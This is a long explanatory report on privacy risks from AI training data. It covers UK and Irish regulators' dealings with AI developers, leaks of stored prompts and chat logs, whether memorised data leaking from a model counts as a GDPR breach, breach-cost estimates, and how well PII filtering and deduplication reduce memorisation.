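The UK regulator, the ICO, has relied more on negotiation. It set up a supervision programme for foundation model developers in 2025. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reports that the ICO picked 11 companies by considering how likely each was to break the law, how large its share of the UK market was and whether it trained on riskier kinds of data. On 8 October 2026 it announced that ten of them had changed their practices or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO had paused its supervision of the eleventh, xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the chatbot Grok.

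The changes include clearer information, better ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards. Privacy Laws & Business gives two examples, which are mostly about information. Anthropic has updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain why it processes personal data at each stage of developing a model. Apple has promised to add details of its training purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters to its documentation. These changes could help Marit find out whether a developer might have used her posts and where to send an objection, but they would not remove her number from a model.

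*The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the ICO accepts it remains unclear how people can get their details removed from a model already trained on them. The regulator also acknowledges that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance with UK data protection law, and DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) reports that the ICO is raising these "boundaries of the law" with the government. This could lead to better technical remedies or to a law that requires less of developers.

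In the meantime, the ICO expects developers to identify a lawful basis, be transparent, let people exercise their rights and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. Poireault reports in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (2026) that the regulator warned that extracted training data may include email signatures, passwords and API keys (codes that give software access to a service). Someone who learns that a model has memorised their password can change it without the developer's help. Marit could change her mobile number too, but she would have to tell all her patients.

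### Ireland's focus on what goes in

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies for the whole EU, has concentrated on the period before training. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), published in September, describes the regulator's supervision of AI products between 2021 and 2025. This work is voluntary and separate from formal inquiries, and lets the regulator influence a product before the company starts processing personal data. The report has sections on the right to object and on data minimisation, which fit an approach that tries to settle problems before training, but none devoted to access, correction or erasure.

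On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission said in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies had planned to train models on private messages. The messages would have come from people who connected an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for them, to their email or messaging accounts. The regulator considers such training a breach of the GDPR, and the companies have now committed not to do it.

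The regulator also told the companies they may not train on special category data, such as health information, unless they fully comply with the GDPR. Several have agreed not to use it, and talks continue. Jameson observes that none of the GDPR's exceptions for such data fits model development neatly, so full compliance may be nearly impossible for general training.

These commitments protect some people who could not have protected themselves. If one of Marit's patients connects an agent to their inbox, the agent can read what Marit wrote about the patient's injury. The regulator reminds people that they can opt out of AI training, but Marit may not have an account with the company or know that the agent exists.

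## Is leakage from a model like a data breach, and what would it cost?

A stolen database usually contains more records than anyone has been able to extract from a model, and the thief can generally trust them. Leakage from a model is harder to notice, and the developer may not know whose data came out. The leak itself would probably cost the developer little. Fines, class actions and deletion orders can cost far more, but they mostly punish companies for how they obtained or used data, whether or not any of it leaks.

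### What the attacker gets

In October 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews reported finding an open storage folder belonging to 302.ai, a service that passes its customers' requests on to models such as ChatGPT and Claude. The folder held 17.6 million files, or 22.72 terabytes, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026). The files included more than 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and dates of birth, and some from a sex doll manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users' Private Conversations* describes a researcher who could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of another app, Chat & Ask AI.

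By comparison, the personal details confirmed in the 2023 attack on ChatGPT belonged to only dozens of people. A bigger budget would have produced more details, but also more text to check, because a model mixes real details with invented ones. Anyone who opened the 302.ai folder got whole conversations with timestamps and had no reason to suspect that a model had invented them.

A single memorised string can still do a lot of damage if it is a password or an access key. Truffle Security searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and training data, and found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets (Ayrey, 2026, *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*). One of them gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data, covering an estimated 3.7 per cent of the world's population. If a model revealed that credential, it could start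 a larger breach than if it revealed every email address it had memorised.

Truffle Security, however, searched datasets and did not test whether any model had memorised the keys. One key for Amazon's cloud service came from a lending company in Brazil. Someone had pasted code containing the key into a chatbot, the conversation ended up in a research dataset, and other users copied that dataset about 18 times. In the Enron experiment, models revealed 2.5 per cent of the email addresses that appeared 14 to 49 times. The rate for a key might well be lower, because a model cannot infer part of a key from somebody's name, as it might with an email address. A developer who trained on one copy of the dataset would also include the key only once. For now, an attacker would do better to download the dataset, where every key is complete and easy to search for.

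### Noticing a leak and stopping it

Dragos, an industrial security company, tested whether anyone was reading the prompts that customers send to AI services. Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the company planted secrets in two million prompts and found breaches at three providers. The secrets were unique web links and working login details, including Amazon cloud keys to empty accounts. Each key was in only one prompt, so an attempt to use it showed that somebody had read that prompt.

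Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, writes that the earliest breach dated from mid-July and that none of the three providers knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October and tried some of the keys in them within hours. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* adds that some of the stolen requests never reached a model because the provider had rejected them. Dragos infers that the attackers were copying requests as they arrived. If so, these thefts did not involve memorisation, and better training data would not have prevented them.

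Some of the stolen requests carried a "zero data retention" setting, which is supposed to stop a provider from storing them. KBY Technologies also reports that a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened the planted links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted its link in a workplace chat, and six devices opened it within two minutes. OpenRouter, which routes requests to many providers, responded to the research in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It announced that it had dropped three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the access points through which customers reach a provider's models. Neither company has said whether the three dropped providers were the three that Dragos caught.

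Extraction from a model's parameters is harder to catch. A prompt that makes a chatbot recite Marit Oldroyd's mobile number may look like any other question about physiotherapists. The developer can search its logs if it knows what to look for, but it has no logs of what people do with a downloaded model. Marit could try Dragos's method by adding to her signature an email address she uses nowhere else. If a stranger wrote to it, she would know that the signature had spread, but not whether the stranger got the address from a model or from the mailing list's archive. Dragos could trace its secrets because it sent each to only one place.

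Organisations also took an average of 247 days to identify and contain an ordinary breach, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

Nobody can recall a stolen database either. 302.ai took its files offline after the researchers contacted it, which stopped further downloads. This would not have affected any copies already made, though the researchers found no evidence that criminals had made any. A developer can similarly limit further leaks from a hosted model by blocking an answer or retiring the model. Releasing a model for download is more like posting the database on a public website. Whether the leak is from a database or a model, the owner of a leaked key can cancel it and make every copy useless, but a patient has no such remedy for a leaked diagnosis.

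### Would the law call it a breach?

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. An unlawful disclosure therefore counts only if a security failure caused it.

If thieves copy a developer's unpublished model, security has failed, but the theft is a personal data breach only if the model contains personal data. Under Hamburg's view, a model never does, so the developer would have nothing to report under this rule. Under the EDPB's test, the model might contain personal data, so the theft might be a breach.

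An attack on a chatbot is a similar case if the attacker gets past safeguards meant to protect personal data. But if a patient asks for a physiotherapist and the chatbot gives out Marit's private number, nobody has broken in and the software has worked as built. Releasing a chatbot without an adequate filter is arguably a failure of security in itself, because the GDPR requires protection appropriate to the risk. One could also argue that the answer is an unlawful disclosure, which other parts of the GDPR already cover, and that calling it a breach would turn every unwanted answer into a security incident. The second reading fits the GDPR's wording better, though the first would give people more protection. Publishing a model's parameters is even harder to describe as a breach of security, since the developer does it on purpose.

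Whether a leak from a model counts as a personal data breach matters because breaches carry reporting deadlines. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a company that controls personal data must report a breach to its data protection authority without undue delay, and where feasible within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk to people is high, Article 34 normally requires the company to tell them as well. A supplier that only processes data on a customer's behalf must tell the customer. A company that fails to meet these duties can be fined up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would extend the deadline to 96 hours and require a report to the authority only when the risk is high.

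A company that loses a database can usually work out who was in it. After a software fault exposed payment details of some ChatGPT subscribers in March 2023, OpenAI could estimate that it had affected 1.2 per cent of those active during a nine-hour period. After an extraction attack, a developer would have to compare logged answers with its training data to find out which details were real, and then work out whom they belonged to. The GDPR makes some allowance for this by accepting approximate numbers and information in stages, and by allowing a public announcement when contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort.

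If a researcher reports that a chatbot recites Marit's signature, the developer can confirm it from the training data and knows how to reach her. It might still decide that it need not report the incident, because the signature has been in a public archive for years and the added risk is small, but it would have to record the incident if it was a breach. If a model fine-tuned on a clinic's letters revealed a patient's injury to a stranger, the developer would probably have to report it. With an open-weight model, the developer may never learn of an extraction, so the 72-hour reporting period may never begin.

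### The evidence of harm

There does not seem to be a well-documented public case in which a criminal extracted someone's details from a model's parameters and used them for fraud or stalking. The closest incidents are ambiguous.

The South Korean company Scatter Lab launched a chatbot called Lee Luda in December 2020, and users soon reported that it was revealing what looked like real names, addresses and bank details. The company had trained it on private messages from users of its dating-advice app. In April 2021 South Korea's privacy regulator fined Scatter Lab about 103 million won, then around $93,000, for misusing the data. But the chatbot's replies came from a stored collection of about 100 million real messages, so the details could have come straight from that collection rather than from the model's parameters.

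In November 2023, a doctoral student emailed Jeremy White, a reporter at *The New York Times*, at an address the student's team had got from GPT-3.5. The model had supplied addresses for more than 30 of the newspaper's employees. White reported that 80 per cent of the work addresses were right, but the personal ones were wrong, some by only a few characters. That pattern fits guessing at least as well as memorisation, because work addresses at one company tend to follow a format.

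*The Guardian* reported a more troubling mistake in June 2025. A man asked WhatsApp's AI assistant for a rail company's helpline number, and it gave him the mobile number of a stranger, James Gray. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, said that Gray's number was already on the web and began with the same five digits as the helpline. The assistant may have memorised the number or generated it by chance while trying to produce the right one, but Gray had reason to object in either case.

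The lack of clear cases is weak evidence that extraction is harmless, since a victim would rarely know where a caller got their number. But if criminals were using models this way on a large scale, investigators would probably have noticed. Criminals already have plenty of stolen files and login details, which are easier to use.

### "It was already public"

Many developers would add that a model trained on the open web reveals only what was on the open web. Anyone who wants Marit's number can find it more quickly and reliably with a search engine than by attacking a model. On this view, a leak is harmful only to the extent that it makes a difference, and leaks of most memorised web text make almost none.

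Some extracted data was already public, which is a good objection to treating every extracted address as a stolen record. The Enron emails have been online for more than 20 years, and researchers chose them partly for that reason. Most of the portraits extracted from Stable Diffusion were also already online.

The objection that the data was already public is weaker when the web has changed since training. GPT-2 could reproduce text that had disappeared from its original pages, so a model may still supply a person's address after she has persuaded a website to remove it. People also post information publicly with a particular audience in mind. Marit posted her number for other members of a mailing list, and did not expect a chatbot to give it to anyone who asked for help with a bad back. The objection does not apply to a model that a company has fine-tuned on customer emails or medical letters.

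Facebook's case shows that regulators and courts may care about the collection of personal details even when some of them were public. Until 2019, scrapers entered phone numbers in bulk into the site's contact-search tools to find the matching profiles. They compiled a list of about 533 million users, which later appeared online. Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta €265 million in November 2022. Two years later, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of personal data can be damage in itself, even without proof of misuse, and suggested that €100 might be adequate compensation in such a case. But the scrapers had linked private numbers to public profiles. Someone who had published her own number would find it harder to show that a model made her lose control of it.

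### How IBM prices a breach

Companies usually take their figure for the cost of a data breach from IBM. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) gives a global average of $4.99 million, a record and 12 per cent more than the year before. According to Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026), the research firm Ponemon Institute studied 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026 for the report, and interviewed more than 3,550 of their managers.

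IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) explains the method. Interviewers ask people who dealt with a breach to estimate its cost by marking a point on a number line, which protects the company's confidentiality better than an exact figure would. Ponemon groups the estimates under four activities, and the 2025 averages were:

| Activity | Examples | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and escalation | Forensic work, audits, crisis management | $1.47 million |
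| Lost business | Downtime, departing customers, damaged reputation | $1.38 million |
| Response after the breach | Help lines, credit monitoring, lawyers, fines | $1.20 million |
| Notification | Letters, calls, dealing with regulators | $0.39 million |

These add up to $4.44 million. In the 2026 edition, detection and lost business again made up nearly two-thirds of the total, according to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*.

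The averages are less precise than they look. IBM acknowledges that Ponemon did not draw a scientific sample, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. IBM also believes the sample leans towards organisations with more mature security and privacy programmes, and it did not test whether organisations that refused to take part had different costs. Much of the cost of lost business is extrapolated from how many customers left or stayed away.

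The 2026 edition also puts the average cost of breaches involving "model inversion" at $6.07 million, the most of any AI-related type. Baker Donelson, a law firm, explains the term as extracting sensitive data from a model. This is the most direct evidence that leakage from models is expensive, but it is not strong. In the 2025 survey, 13 per cent of 600 organisations reported a breach involving their AI models or applications, and 24 per cent of those, or about 19 organisations, named model inversion. They could name several types of attack for the same incident. The 2026 average covers the whole breach, so it may include the cost of ordinary files that the attackers also took. Without descriptions of the incidents, we cannot tell whether any of these models had memorised what the attackers obtained.

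### Why the cost per record does not scale

The 2025 edition puts the cost of a breach at $160 for each customer record. IBM warns against multiplying this figure by the number of people affected when a breach involves millions of records. The figure comes from breaches of 2,960 to 113,620 records, because Ponemon leaves out very small and very large ones.

Many costs barely depend on the number of records. A forensic investigator has to find out how the attacker got in whether the attacker took 3,000 records or 30,000. Dividing that bill by the number of records gives a high cost per record for a small breach and a low one for a large breach. In 2014 Jay Jacobs, a data scientist, fitted a curve to earlier Ponemon data:

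ln(cost) = 7.68 + 0.76 · ln(records)

With this formula, doubling the number of records multiplies the cost by 2^0.76, or about 1.7. It gives these results:

| Records | Estimated total | Cost per record |
|---|---|---|
| 374 | $195,000 | $522 |
| 3,000 | $950,000 | $317 |
| 100,000 | $13.7 million | $137 |
| 10 million | $452 million | $45 |

The data is old, individual breaches differ widely from the curve, and the 374 and 10 million rows lie outside the range of the data behind it. The curve still shows why a flat $160 is likely to be too low for a small breach and far too high for a very large one.

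Judging by another of IBM's figures, the cost of a breach depends little on how personal the data is. Stolen customer data that the breached company had already anonymised cost $115 per record in 2025, 72 per cent of the $160 for identifiable customers. A company that discovers an intruder has to investigate regardless of what was taken. If the same applies to models, removing names from the training data might save less than the full $160 per record.

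### Other estimates of breach costs

Sasha Romanosky, an economist at the RAND Corporation, found a much lower cost for a typical incident in *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (2016). He analysed a commercial database of more than 12,000 events, some with known costs. The average data breach cost almost $6 million, but the median was $170,000. He estimated that a typical cyber incident cost a company 0.4 per cent of its annual revenue, and concluded that many firms may have little financial reason to spend much more on security.

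A few very expensive breaches explain the gap between the average and the median. If nine breaches cost $200,000 each and a tenth costs $50 million, the average is $5.2 million, although none of the ten cost close to that. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020) found the same pattern, with typical losses of about $200,000 and one incident in ten above $20 million. It drew on the same database as Romanosky, so it does not independently confirm his findings. The database also relies on costs that became public, so it omits much of the lost business that IBM tries to estimate.

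Share prices offer a check on those hidden losses, because investors should account for departing customers. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004) found that companies lost 2.1 per cent of their market value within two days of announcing a security breach. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006) looked at privacy breaches and found a fall of about 0.6 per cent, which soon faded. Kamiya and colleagues (2021) found a loss of about 1 per cent when attackers took consumers' financial information, and no clear effect otherwise. One per cent of a large company's value can be hundreds of millions of dollars. But the data that moved share prices was card and social security numbers, which are much more useful to a thief than the email addresses researchers usually extract from models.

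### What would 374 addresses cost?

In the Enron experiment, GPT-J revealed an average of 374 real email addresses in response to blank email headers. Suppose a company that offered such a model had to treat this as a breach. Suppose also that each address counts as one customer record, that all of them belong to different living people, and that IBM's 2025 rate applies. The cost would be:

374 × $160 = $59,840

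Jacobs's formula gives $195,000. Both figures are extrapolations, since 374 is about an eighth the size of the smallest breach in IBM's sample. The average Indian breach in the 2026 study involved 39,500 records (IBM, *India Records Its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach*, 2026). Both estimates are probably too high for these addresses, which belonged to a company that went bankrupt in 2001, because nobody would pay for credit monitoring after an old work address appeared in a chatbot's answer.

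The legal costs are on a different scale. Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, people can sue a private company that collects their fingerprints, voiceprints or face measurements without informing them and getting written consent. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or their actual losses if those are higher. The state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that they don't have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. Since August 2024, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count only once.

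The Act does not cover email addresses, so the comparison is with a hypothetical company that measured the faces of 374 people in Illinois to train a recognition model. It would be liable for between $374,000 and $1.87 million, plus legal fees. For a million people, the liability would in theory be at least $1 billion, though cases usually settle for less. Facebook paid $650 million over a feature that recognised faces in users' photographs. Clearview AI, which built a face-search engine from scraped pictures, could not afford a large cash settlement and agreed in June 2024 to give the class a 23 per cent stake in the company. A court approved the deal in March 2025.

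The cost of retraining after a deletion order depends almost entirely on the model. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic needed for training at six operations per parameter per token. GPT-J has 6 billion parameters and trained on 402 billion tokens:

6 × 6 billion × 402 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10²² operations

A modern AI chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 10,000 hours. At $3 an hour, that is $30,000, half the notional cost of the leak. This assumes that the clean data is ready and the first attempt works. Stanford University's AI Index estimated that the computing for GPT-4's original training cost $78 million, and the largest models since then have probably cost more.

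| Event | Main assumption | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Responding to the leak of 374 addresses | $160 per record | $59,840 |
| The same, by Jacobs's formula | Cost rises with records^0.76 | $195,000 |
| Compensating 374 people for loss of control | €100 each, as in the Facebook case | €37,400 |
| Illinois claim by 374 people | $1,000 to $5,000 each, for face data | $374,000 to $1.87 million |
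| Retraining GPT-J | Computing only | $30,000 |
| Retraining GPT-4 | Computing only, at 2023 prices | $78 million |
| Fine for unlawful training | As in Italy's annulled OpenAI decision | €15 million |

The table lists possible outcomes, but not how likely they are. The largest sums don't depend on a leak. A company can owe damages in Illinois, for instance, even if it keeps every face template secure. Memorisation may still make such costs more likely, because a chatbot that reproduces Marit's signature gives her and any regulator evidence of what the developer collected.

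### How much is prevention worth?

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a company should spend to prevent a loss. Suppose a leak has probability p if the company spends nothing and would cost it L. The expected loss is then p · L. In one of the two families of cases they studied, spending an amount z reduces the probability by a constant proportion for each extra dollar, so the company wants to minimise:

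p · L · e^(−kz) + z

Here k measures how effective the spending is. The minimum comes where the last dollar spent saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, at z = ln(k · p · L) / k. As a share of the expected loss, this is:

z / (p · L) = ln(x) / x, where x = k · p · L

This share peaks at 1/e, or about 37 per cent, when x equals e (about 2.72). If x is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves no more than it costs, and the company should spend nothing. Gordon and Loeb found the same ceiling for their other family of cases. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that other plausible relationships between spending and risk can justify up to 50 per cent, so the ceiling is not universal. People sometimes misread the 37 per cent maximum as the recommended amount to spend.

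If the company with the 374 addresses puts the chance of a costly leak at 10 per cent a year, its expected annual loss is about $6,000, and it should spend at most about $2,200 a year on prevention, which is barely a week's pay for an engineer. If it also faced a 1 per cent annual chance of a $15 million fine for a leak, the expected loss would rise by $150,000 and the spending limit by about $55,000. The liability argument is therefore much stronger where regulators or courts impose large penalties for the leak itself.

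This calculation counts only the company's losses. The people whose details leak may have to change their numbers, deal with unwanted calls or put up with strangers knowing about an illness, and the company pays for this only if it is forced to. Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended the model in 2015 to include such costs, which economists call externalities. They found that including them raises the best level of spending for society by at most 37 per cent of the expected harm to others. If a leak cost each of the 374 people $300 in time and trouble, the total would be $112,200, and with a 10 per cent chance of a leak, the ceiling on worthwhile spending would rise by about $4,100. Most of the money worth spending would then benefit people who are not the company's customers, and a company that considered only its own losses would not spend it.

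After an ordinary breach, customers know whom to blame, and some of them leave. Marit never had an account with the developer, so she cannot take her business elsewhere. She also could not easily prove that a nuisance caller got her number from this model. Illinois avoids this problem for faces and voices by setting damages in advance and not requiring proof of harm, but its Act would not cover her phone number.

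## Does filtering personal data or removing duplicates before training help?

Both help, but neither reliably protects a particular person. Removing repeated passages has made language models copy about a tenth as much of their training text, without making the models worse. Filters catch most personal details that have a recognisable format, such as phone numbers, but miss much of the rest. A detail that appears in many different texts can survive deduplication.

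### What the European guidelines recommend

Under the GDPR, developers may process only the personal data they need for their purpose. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which were open for comment until 30 October 2026, apply this principle, data minimisation, to training data taken from the web. They cover companies that scrape the web themselves, hire someone to do it or reuse another organisation's scraped dataset. They also cover fine-tuning, so they affect many companies that never build a model from scratch (Rijo, *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*, 2026). According to PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026), the EDPB does not object to large training sets, only to personal data that the developer does not need.

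Some measures apply before collection. The EDPB suggests leaving out websites that by their nature hold sensitive data, such as platforms used mainly by children, and websites whose operators clearly object to scraping. Operators can object with a CAPTCHA or a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that crawlers should avoid. If the archive of Marit Oldroyd's mailing list had such a file, a developer that respected it would not collect her posts from there, but might still collect copies from other sites. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, ignoring robots.txt now counts against a developer that relies on legitimate interests. Developers can also exclude types of data, such as bank transactions and locations, if they can separate them from the rest.

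The EDPB recommends filtering data after collection to find strings with a fixed format. For instance, a UK mobile number has 11 digits and starts with 07. A program with that rule will find 07700 900142 in an email signature, but will miss the same number if a voicemail transcript has it in words ("double-seven double-oh").

Developers can also replace names with pseudonyms. If a program changes "Marit Oldroyd" to "Person 4471" wherever the name appears, a model can still learn how her posts relate to each other. But an attacker can also link the posts, and needs to recognise only one to know who wrote the others. If the program leaves her phone number next to the pseudonym, anyone can call it to find out who she is. Replacing every name with the same blank marker is safer, but the model then learns less about who did what.

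The last option is to replace real examples with artificial ones, called synthetic data. Invented signatures could teach a model what a signature looks like without including Marit's. But invented text cannot teach a model facts about real people, and if the program that writes it was trained on real emails, the text may reproduce some of them.

Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, finds a contradiction in the EDPB's position. The EDPB accepts that a company crawling the open web may not know what personal data it has collected, yet expects the company to define precise filters before it starts. The commentary concludes that developers will in practice have to document their diligence rather than show a measured reduction in harm. That may be too pessimistic, because a developer can inspect a random sample of its data and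 estimate what its filters have missed. Academic researchers have done this with a dataset far too large to read in full.

### How much filters miss

Programs that search text for names and addresses make mistakes. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) cites results from clinical notes in which such a program found 97 per cent of names but only 80 per cent of the numbers that identify care units. A program that finds 97 per cent of names would miss 30,000 in a collection with a million.

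Lukas and colleagues then tested this scrubbing on GPT-2 Large, a model with 774 million parameters, which they fine-tuned on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. An attacker who generated about four million tokens recovered 23 per cent of the personal details in the training data, and 30 per cent of the personal details in the output were real. When they scrubbed the cases before training, both figures fell to zero.

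The zero could miss some leaks, because the same software scrubbed the training data and searched the output for personal details. A name it failed to recognise could stay in the training data and appear in the output without being counted. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements are a lower bound, and conclude that scrubbing cannot fully prevent leakage. Scrubbing also did little to hide which documents had been used for training. A membership inference attack could still rank a training sentence above an unseen one 82 per cent of the time, down from 96 per cent without scrubbing. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent.

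An imperfect filter can still be very useful. Suppose Marit's email address appears 100 times and a filter removes 97 copies, leaving three. In the Enron experiment, the model was about 80 times as likely to output an address that appeared at least 50 times as one that appeared two or three times, so the filter could greatly reduce the risk. But this assumes the filter misses copies at random. If it doesn't recognise an address written as "marit.oldroyd at harrowlane dot example", and her signature always uses that form, it will miss all 100.

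Images are harder to filter than text. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. Its curators had run a face detector over the images, and the download software blurs every detected face unless the user turns this off.

Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1 per cent of the collection, or 12.8 million samples. They found credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports, birth certificates and social security numbers. They do not give a reliable total because their search software raised so many false alarms. It flagged government identity numbers in about 4,100 captions and in the text of about 2,800 images, but many were random strings of digits.

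Hong and colleagues searched for résumés by keyword and checked the 3,634 resulting images by hand. Of these, 805 showed legible résumés or cover letters that did not look fake, and the researchers could match 168 of those to a real person's online profile or to news coverage. Scaling up to the full collection gives an estimate of between 136,000 and 200,000 such matchable images. Some of the résumés disclosed disabilities, criminal records or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

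The face detector missed at least 100 million images of real faces, by the audit's estimate. It had found 90.5 per cent of faces in the curators' own test, so misses on this scale were to be expected in a collection of billions. Among 139 pictures of people whose full names appeared with their race, religion or sexual orientation, the detector had marked faces in only 119. The curators also published the position of every face it found, which makes it easier for anyone to cut the faces out.

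The audit also shows the limits of excluding websites. Hong and colleagues traced one social security number to a picture of a military document that someone had posted on a social media account in the holder's name. CommonPool's copy came from a different site, which would still have hosted the picture if the owner had deleted the original post. CommonPool also relies on copies of the web made between 2014 and 2022, before many websites changed their robots.txt files to keep AI crawlers out.

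A model trained on CommonPool might not reproduce the passports, because many of the pictures may appear only once, and image generators have mostly reproduced pictures that appeared many times. The more immediate risk is that anyone can download the collection, and people had done so more than two million times by the time of the audit.

### Why context defeats pattern matching

Suppose a member of Marit's mailing list writes, "She's back at the clinic, but her hands still shake." The sentence contains no name, number or address, so a filter would miss it. Yet everyone on the list knows who "she" is and learns something about her health.

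Hannah Brown and colleagues argue in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) that filtering language has a general problem, because whether a sentence is private depends on who wrote it, who was meant to read it and what the readers already know, and none of this has a fixed format. What counts as private can also change. The name of someone's street may be harmless until that person has to hide from a violent partner. Brown and colleagues accept that filtering reduces the risk by an unknown amount, but think that removing everything that could be used to infer private information might leave almost no text.

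Pattern matching also removes information that should be kept. A suicide helpline's number looks like any other phone number, but it is one of the most important for a chatbot to get right. Developers can list such exceptions, but only the ones they think of.

Removing obvious identifiers may not be enough, even if a filter finds them all. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which attackers used LLMs to reconstruct or infer removed details from the clues left in the text. For example, if a post says that Marit has a Norwegian first name and is the only physiotherapist in a village, deleting "Marit" protects her very little.

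Unlike pattern matching, a language model can use context when it filters. *Privasis* (2026) describes a large collection of artificial private records, made partly to train small models to remove whatever an instruction specifies. In its tests, even the leading LLMs of early 2026 struggled to clean long records, so its method divides each record into smaller pieces. Newer models may do better.

Such a filter would need a manageable amount of computation. Processing a token with a finished model takes about two operations per parameter, compared with six in training. A filter with a tenth as many parameters as the model being trained could therefore process the whole training set with about 3 per cent of the training computation (0.2 / 6). Writing out a cleaned version of every page would roughly double that. But even a very capable filter cannot detect that the members of one mailing list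 will recognise the woman with shaking hands, unless that information is in the text.

### How a program finds duplicates

Deduplication avoids some of these difficulties because it does not require recognising personal data. It targets repetition, which makes memorisation much more likely whatever the text is about. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) used two deduplication methods in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*.

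Exact-substring matching finds any run of at least 50 tokens that appears more than once, even in the middle of otherwise different pages. The program lists every position in the dataset and sorts the list alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts identical passages next to each other, so the program only has to compare neighbours rather than every pair of passages, which would take far too long.

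Near-duplicate matching finds whole pages that are almost the same, such as two copies of a news report with different dates. The program breaks each page into overlapping sequences of, say, five tokens and compares the two sets of sequences, A and B:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity, J, of two pages is the number of token sequences they share, divided by the number of different sequences in the two pages combined. A page of 200 tokens has 196 five-token sequences. If a copy differs by one token in the middle, five sequences change, so the pages share 191 out of 201 and J is 0.95. Two unrelated pages have a J close to 0.

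To avoid comparing every pair directly, the program gives each page a list of numerical fingerprints, calculated so that the chance of any one fingerprint matching equals J. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 fingerprints in 450 groups of 20, and examined a pair of pages more closely if all 20 fingerprints matched in at least one group. The probability of this is:

1 − (1 − J²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The method flags 99.5 per cent of page pairs with a J of 0.8 but only 0.04 per cent of those with a J of 0.5, so it finds nearly all close copies and rarely flags pages that merely have a lot in common.

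### How much less the models copy

Lee and colleagues applied both methods to C4, a widely used collection of web pages. One 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in it. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the original collection and on each of the two deduplicated versions, and had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt. They then measured how much of the output belonged to runs of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data:

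| Training data | Copied after one pass through the data | Copied after two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Near-duplicate pages removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

The table also suggests that training on the same data many times undoes some of the benefit of deduplication. Training twice on a page resembles training once on two copies of it, and copying rose after the second pass for both deduplicated versions.

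Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, explain that removing duplicates has such a large effect because models generate repeated sequences disproportionately often. They found that models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. Over that range, the rate grows roughly with the cube of the number of copies, so removing half the copies would reduce it about eightfold. A model trained on deduplicated data emitted about 20 times less training text. The membership inference methods they tested also did little better than chance on sequences that appeared only once.

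Removing duplicates may help less with personal details. Lukas and colleagues found that leakage from their fine-tuned models rose in proportion to the number of copies, so going from ten copies to one would reduce leakage by a factor of ten rather than 1,000. They suggest that the results may differ because Kandpal and colleagues studied arbitrary text in models trained from scratch. Nobody seems to have settled which relationship holds for phone numbers in a large modern model.

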